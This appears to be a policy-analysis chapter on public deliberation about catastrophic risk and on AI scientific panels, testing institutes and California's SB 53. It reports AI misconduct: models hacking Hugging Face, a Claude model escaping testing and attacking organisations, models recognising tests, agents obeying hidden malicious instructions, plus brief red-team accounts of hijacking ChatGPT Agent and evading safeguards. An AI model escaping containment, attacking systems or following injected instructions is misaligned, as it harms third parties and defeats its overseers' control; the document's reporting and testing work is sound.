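Cremer and Kemp want the public to do more than apply pressure. They call the study of existential risk elitist, meaning that its researchers influence decisions even though a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce such a group. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and it has supplied ideas to the British government and the UN. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to examine the policies it recommends, and a wider group of ordinary people to approve them.

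The most convincing reason for public deliberation is that policies on new technologies involve values. People who hope that technology will transform human life see a slowdown as a serious loss, while others see it as a sensible precaution. Expertise in virology or computing doesn't settle who is right.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that diverse groups make better judgements, citing models by Hong and Page in which a diverse group solves problems better than a more uniform group of individually better problem solvers. But in the extinction tournament, forecasts by educated members of the public were clearly less accurate than those by experts and superforecasters. Diversity may help more with thinking of dangers than with estimating them, since the second bioengineering scan, which had participants from more countries, produced a very different list from the first.

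Their third reason is that voters restrain governments, because people are unlikely to accept a catastrophe that could kill them. They cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons. But *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) found that about 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Voters seem more likely to stop their government from endangering them than from endangering foreigners.

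A sensible division of labour would have specialists estimate the dangers and citizens judge which risks and remedies are acceptable. Sending every recommendation on AI to a citizens' assembly would take too long, so it would be better to save assemblies for drastic measures, such as banning a field of research or greatly increasing surveillance.

### How public campaigns can backfire

Frightened people may accept bad policies. Cremer and Kemp point to the Patriot Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and which greatly expanded American surveillance. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for severity. The powers may not have caused the deaths, because governments that respond badly may use them more often. Still, the risk of bad policy is a reason to campaign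 for specific measures instead of raising general alarm.

Polarisation is a more immediate danger for AI policy. As late as March 2026, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to let states keep enforcing their own AI laws. But Democrats have since campaigned successfully against technology companies allied with the president, so voters may come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

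Rees's best example, the Pope's letter on climate change, shows how a famous messenger can lose the audience that a campaign most needs. Li and colleagues (2016) surveyed 2,755 Americans about the letter. People who had heard of it were no more concerned about the climate overall, but liberals and conservatives among them were further apart, and conservative Catholics who knew of it considered the Pope less credible on the subject. A single survey can't prove that the letter caused these differences, and Rees's claim was mainly about Latin America, Africa and East Asia.

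Scientists who campaign may lose their standing as neutral advisers, though experiments suggest this depends on what they ask for. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist. Calling for action on climate change didn't reduce the scientist's credibility, but recommending more nuclear power stations did. Openly taking a party's side seems worse. Zhang (2023) told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal less and were much less likely to request its articles on Covid-19. A foresight institution that needs support from both parties could leave campaigning to outside scientists and publish its evidence for everyone to use.

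Finally, a public warning can give dangerous people ideas. In a 1999 memo that a reporter found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying they were worried about how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda never managed to use one, but the memo shows that the worry is realistic. Campaigners can reduce the risk by describing a danger without explaining how to create it. This is easy for AI, where most of the public argument is about what companies should be allowed to build, but much harder for a pathogen that a small group could make now. In that case, scientists should warn officials privately and give them time to act before warning the public.

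## Scientific panels and government institutes on AI

Politicians who want to respond to public concern about AI can now get advice from several official scientific bodies, none of which existed before 2023.

| Body | Started | Main work | Information about unreleased AI models | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | Summarises research on the risks of advanced AI | Mostly what companies publish | None |
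| UN scientific panel | 2025 | Summarises research on AI's benefits and risks | Mostly what companies publish | None |
| EU scientific panel | 2026 | Advises the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act | Can ask the European Commission to demand documents | Can issue an alert that lets the Commission act |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Tests AI models and their safeguards | Early access, if companies agree | None over releases |
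| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2023, under another name | Tests AI models and helps to set standards | Early access, if companies agree | None over releases |

It is too early to tell whether any of these bodies has reduced a risk. Outsiders can observe whether a body delivers its reports on time, what information it gets, and whether officials then do something they weren't already planning to do. The last is the hardest to establish, because the bodies cover the same dangers at the same time and share members. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel, so the same warning from all three would not amount to three independent opinions.

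### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to representatives of civil society and of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they didn't do so for this report.

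This makes the report quicker to produce but easier for a government to disown. The United States had an expert on the first edition's advisory panel, but the second edition doesn't list the United States among the countries on the panel. The report isn't completely separate from government, since staff of the UK AI Security Institute provide much of its secretariat.

To keep up with the speed of AI progress, the International AI Safety Report published two short updates between its full editions, in October and November 2025, and narrowed its second edition to risks from the most advanced systems. The second edition dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, though the UN panel covers much of this material. The narrower scope helps readers who are worried about catastrophes.

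Nobody seems to have published a study of how governments use the International AI Safety Report, which makes no policy recommendations that a researcher could look for in a law. One contribution that can be traced is the evidence dilemma. Bengio set it out in the first edition, California's expert working group quoted the passage five months later, and the UN panel used the same term in 2026. This looks like conceptual use, but shared authors explain some of it. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, also worked on the international one. The idea may have spread through these people rather than because officials read it and changed their minds.

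### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Minkara (2026) reports that an advisory group had spent nearly a year studying international discussions of AI and concluded that these discussions needed a firmer factual basis. The panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and they serve until February 2029. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against them, although two are American, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

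The United Nations panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. Its main conclusion is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. Many standard tests are now too easy to show which of two very capable models is better, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

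The report acknowledges what the panel doesn't know. It says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that researchers know little about the size of the danger. On jobs, it cites a relative fall of about 15% in the employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect.

This panel worked quickly, though critics usually complain that international panels are slow. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praises how quickly experts from different countries and disciplines agreed on core issues. But agreement is easier when the conclusions are general, and the report states that no member has to endorse every point in it. The report warned that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face,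 a company that hosts AI models. The warning was right, but it didn't specify which systems a minister should worry about or what to do about them.

The panel's remit also limits its usefulness on existential risk. The General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from it, so the panel can't assess autonomous weapons, or biological and chemical weapons in military hands. The panel must also cover languages, schools, farming and children's rights as well as catastrophes. That breadth probably wins support from governments that care more about access to AI than about losing control of it, but it leaves less room for the most extreme dangers.

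Like the IPCC, the panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do. The secretary-general, António Guterres, gave the practical advice himself at the launch, saying "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Leaving such advice to him protects the scientists' neutrality, but neither he nor the panel can pass laws.

Governments discussed the findings on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September.

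The summary offers slight evidence of the panel's influence. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement. The first included the point that countries need "capacity, not access alone", and the second concerned continuing gaps in computing power, data and skills. The panel had made nearly the same argument in similar words a week earlier. But developing countries had been calling for help with AI capacity for years, and the UN's Global Digital Compact had addressed the subject in 2024. The panel may have supplied the wording for a view that most delegations already held.

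The dialogue didn't commit any government to a policy. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a more specific task. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks between governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a UN review in September 2027.

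The panel has to present its findings at every dialogue, and its first full report is due in time for the New York meeting. It has also begun to publish short briefs on particular subjects, which could help with events between annual reports. Its timetable is fixed, like that of the ozone assessments, but governments haven't promised to base their decisions on this panel's findings. A good test of its influence in 2027 would be whether the priorities governments agree on include anything from its report that few of them had asked for beforehand.

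### Europe's alert procedure

The EU panel is the only one of the three with a formal way to trigger action. It has 60 experts, whom the European Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, and its main job is to advise the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose AI models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains its strongest power, the qualified alert. The procedure works roughly as follows:

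1. Panel members suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the AI Act's criteria for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets these criteria if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it.
2. If they need more evidence, a third of the members can authorise a request for the Commission to demand documents from the company. The AI Office can refuse.
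3. A simple majority of the panel approves the alert, which must give the relevant facts and the reasons for concern.
4. The Commission can then demand information, test the model or request changes. It can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which obliges the company to assess and reduce its dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

This design handles false alarms sensibly, because a majority of independent experts must agree before the alert goes out, and the alert starts an investigation rather than a ban. It also gives the panel indirect access to company documents, which most of the proposed foresight institutions lacked.

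The panel doesn't appear to have issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work so far and mentions no alerts. But the panel has contributed to an investigation of two serious incidents. One was the Hugging Face attack. In the other, which Anthropic disclosed, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

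The order of events helps to show how much the panel mattered:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The Commission appoints the panel |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 29 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information to AI companies |
| 9 October | The panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
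| October and November | The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, using some questions from the panel |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings |

The Commission asked the two companies about every case in which a model had escaped its test environment, including whether anyone in the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The panel supplied some of the questions, which is a modest instrumental use of its advice. The panel probably didn't cause the investigation. The companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the AI Office had asked developers about security and monitoring six weeks before the panel's special meeting.

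Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that both companies had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. This illustrates why a legal right to information matters. The investigation could still end without any action. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, formal proceedings were expected in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

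The AI Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts some research, and lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that this exemption covers testing. But Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the panel could correctly identify a dangerous model in a laboratory, but the Commission could not act until the company released it.

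The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission didn't get full powers to enforce them until August 2026. The scientific panel's alerts would have been most useful during that year. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that officials planned to rely on them in the meantime. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so it existed for only two of those twelve months.

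Politics also affected who could join the panel. EU governments had to approve the regulation that set it up, and they insisted on national quotas. Each country normally gets at least one expert, and at least 80% of the members must come from the EU or four closely linked countries. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that very small countries could all supply specialists in advanced AI. He also complained in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that earlier European groups had consisted of generalists who were too far from the technology.

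The final membership partly addresses his criticism. Ten of the 60 experts come from outside Europe's quota countries, including Bengio and the American researcher Miles Brundage, and several of the Europeans work for groups that test advanced models. Quotas may still have kept out some stronger candidates. But governments had to approve the panel's rules, and without quotas the panel might have taken longer to set up or never existed.

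### Government institutes that test AI models

Panels that summarise research depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The UN panel found that AI companies design most of the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers decide to share. It concluded that assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill".

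Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models directly. The British institute grew out of the 2023 AI taskforce and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute began within the Department of Commerce in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it more on national security and American competitiveness.

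Neither institute started with a legal right to test models before release, so both have relied on agreements with companies, such as those that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the American institute in August 2024. The two institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published the Claude results about four weeks after the model's release, so the public couldn't use them to judge its safety before release.

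Later tests changed what companies did. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers had thought other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for misleading the AI and showed that an attacker could take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one working day.

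The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The company gave the testers unusually deep access, including versions of its models with some protections removed and details of how its monitoring worked. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software and enforcement rules in response. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the institutes had found a way to evade its safeguards that worked across many kinds of dangerous request, and that it had redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

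These are some of the clearest examples of instrumental use by any of the AI bodies. The testers found a specific fault, told the people who could fix it, and saw a change within days or months. However, the companies published these accounts, and they benefit from showing that they cooperate. They also had good reason to make the repairs, since a security flaw can drive away customers. None of the repairs required a company to delay or cancel a release, which would be a much harder test of the institutes' influence.

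The UN panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that the companies set these thresholds themselves and nobody outside has to verify them. An institute could contribute to a decision to restrict a model by telling the company that the model is more dangerous than the company thought. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, because both sides may prefer to keep the exchange private.

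Effects on government decisions are harder to find. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The navy, several other federal agencies and some states had restricted DeepSeek months earlier, mostly because of worries about data reaching China, so the evaluation gave them another reason for an existing policy. The British institute advises ministers privately, so its effect on them may be larger than outsiders can see.

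Critics argue that an institute can't hold companies to account if it needs their permission to test their models. A company that dislikes a finding could offer less access next time, which gives testers a reason to be tactful in public. A legal right of access would remove that threat. The European Commission now has the power to evaluate models itself or appoint members of the panel to do it.

Legal powers don't solve the whole problem. In an open letter to EU leaders described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three campaign groups and others, including the AI scientist Stuart Russell, point out that Europe's most demanding rules still rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as how much computing power went into a model. Voluntary cooperation can also produce information that a regulator wouldn't have known to request,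 such as which parts of a monitoring system its designers trust least. The best arrangement is probably a legal minimum that every company has to meet, with deeper cooperation on top.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a US task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Clayton has access to intelligence on foreign AI programmes that no scientific panel can see. But he works for the president and handles classified information, so outsiders may never learn what the task force recommends. Two months after the announcement, it is too soon to tell whether the task force has changed any decisions.

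### From an expert report to a law in California

A temporary group in California offers the best chance to trace an AI body's advice into legislation. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. He then asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a working group on how the state should govern such models. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June, but didn't endorse any bill. That September Newsom signed SB 53, written by Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047.

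Comparing the report only with SB 53 would make the group look very influential, so the table includes the vetoed bill too.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Publish a plan, with sensitive parts removed | Disclose safety and security practices | Large developers publish a plan and review it yearly |
| Tests before release | Keep records and test for serious dangers | Disclose testing | Publish a report with each new model; large developers include a summary of their risk assessments |
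| Training data | No disclosure rule | Disclose how companies obtain it | No disclosure rule |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | Independent assessment, with legal protection for outside researchers | State how far outsiders took part; no audit or protection for researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Protect staff and contractors | Protect them, and consider covering dangers that break no law | Protect employees who work on safety risks, including when no law is broken |
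| Incidents | Developers report within 72 hours | Developers must report, and users may | Developers usually report within 15 days; the public may also report |
| Companies covered | Based on computing power and training cost | Use computing power with other measures, and update them | Based on computing power, with stricter rules above $500 million in yearly revenue; officials review the definitions yearly |
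| Preventing harm | Take reasonable care, and be able to shut the model down | Not among its main recommendations | No such duty |

SB 53 follows the working group closely on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. It leaves out three of the group's other ideas: disclosure of training data, protection for outside researchers and serious independent assessment. A separate California law already required some disclosure of training data, so that omission matters less than the other two.

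But the legislature had approved versions of most of these rules in 2024, before the group existed. The claim that the report influenced SB 53 therefore passes a hoop test, because the two match, but the match is only weak evidence of influence. Stronger evidence comes from provisions that SB 53 shares with the report but not with SB 1047, such as the public reports on each new model and the channel for members of the public to report incidents. Neither is conclusive, because many companies already published reports on their models and other industries have public reporting systems.

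The first substantial version of SB 53, in early 2025, covered whistleblowers and a public computing centre, both of which came from SB 1047. Wiener added the rules on safety plans and incidents in July, three weeks after the final report, and said that they drew on it. The legislature also praised the group's principles in the law itself. This is stronger evidence of the report's influence than similar wording, but Wiener needed the governor's signature, so he had a reason to credit the governor's own experts. A private memo from Wiener explaining the changes to colleagues would be more convincing.

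The group's influence was limited. It supported independent assessment, and the July version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement in September. The remaining rules were much cheaper for companies. Sixteen AI companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety plans, so SB 53 partly turned that promise into a legal duty. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

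A bill like SB 53 would probably have reached Newsom without the group. Wiener was determined to try again, the legislature had already supported a tougher bill, and removing the general duty to prevent harm had weakened the industry's case against the legislation. The group probably contributed most by making Newsom more willing to sign. He had criticised SB 1047, Wiener's first bill, for covering only the largest and most expensive models, but this is also true of SB 53, so that objection can't have been decisive. Signing a narrower bill that followed his own experts' advice carried less political risk than signing SB 1047. The group also seems to have encouraged legislators to rely on disclosure instead of liability.

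Even this limited effect is impressive for a group that worked for only nine months. It had advantages that the UN panel lacks: the governor had asked for its advice, a sympathetic senator had a bill ready, and both needed a compromise. But it was temporary, so it couldn't check whether companies obeyed the law or push for audits after Wiener dropped them.

Other states then borrowed from California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold and published safety plans. The act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added yearly independent audits from 2028. The working group's final report had supported independent assessment about a year earlier, but Illinois may have taken the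 idea from SB 1047, the failed California bill, which also included audits.

It is harder to tell whether SB 53 makes anyone safer. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company above the threshold. Companies can be fined for breaking their own safety plans, but a published plan may still be a poor one. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of the incidents companies report. The reporting rule isn't working if those summaries are nearly empty while journalists and researchers keep finding serious incidents.
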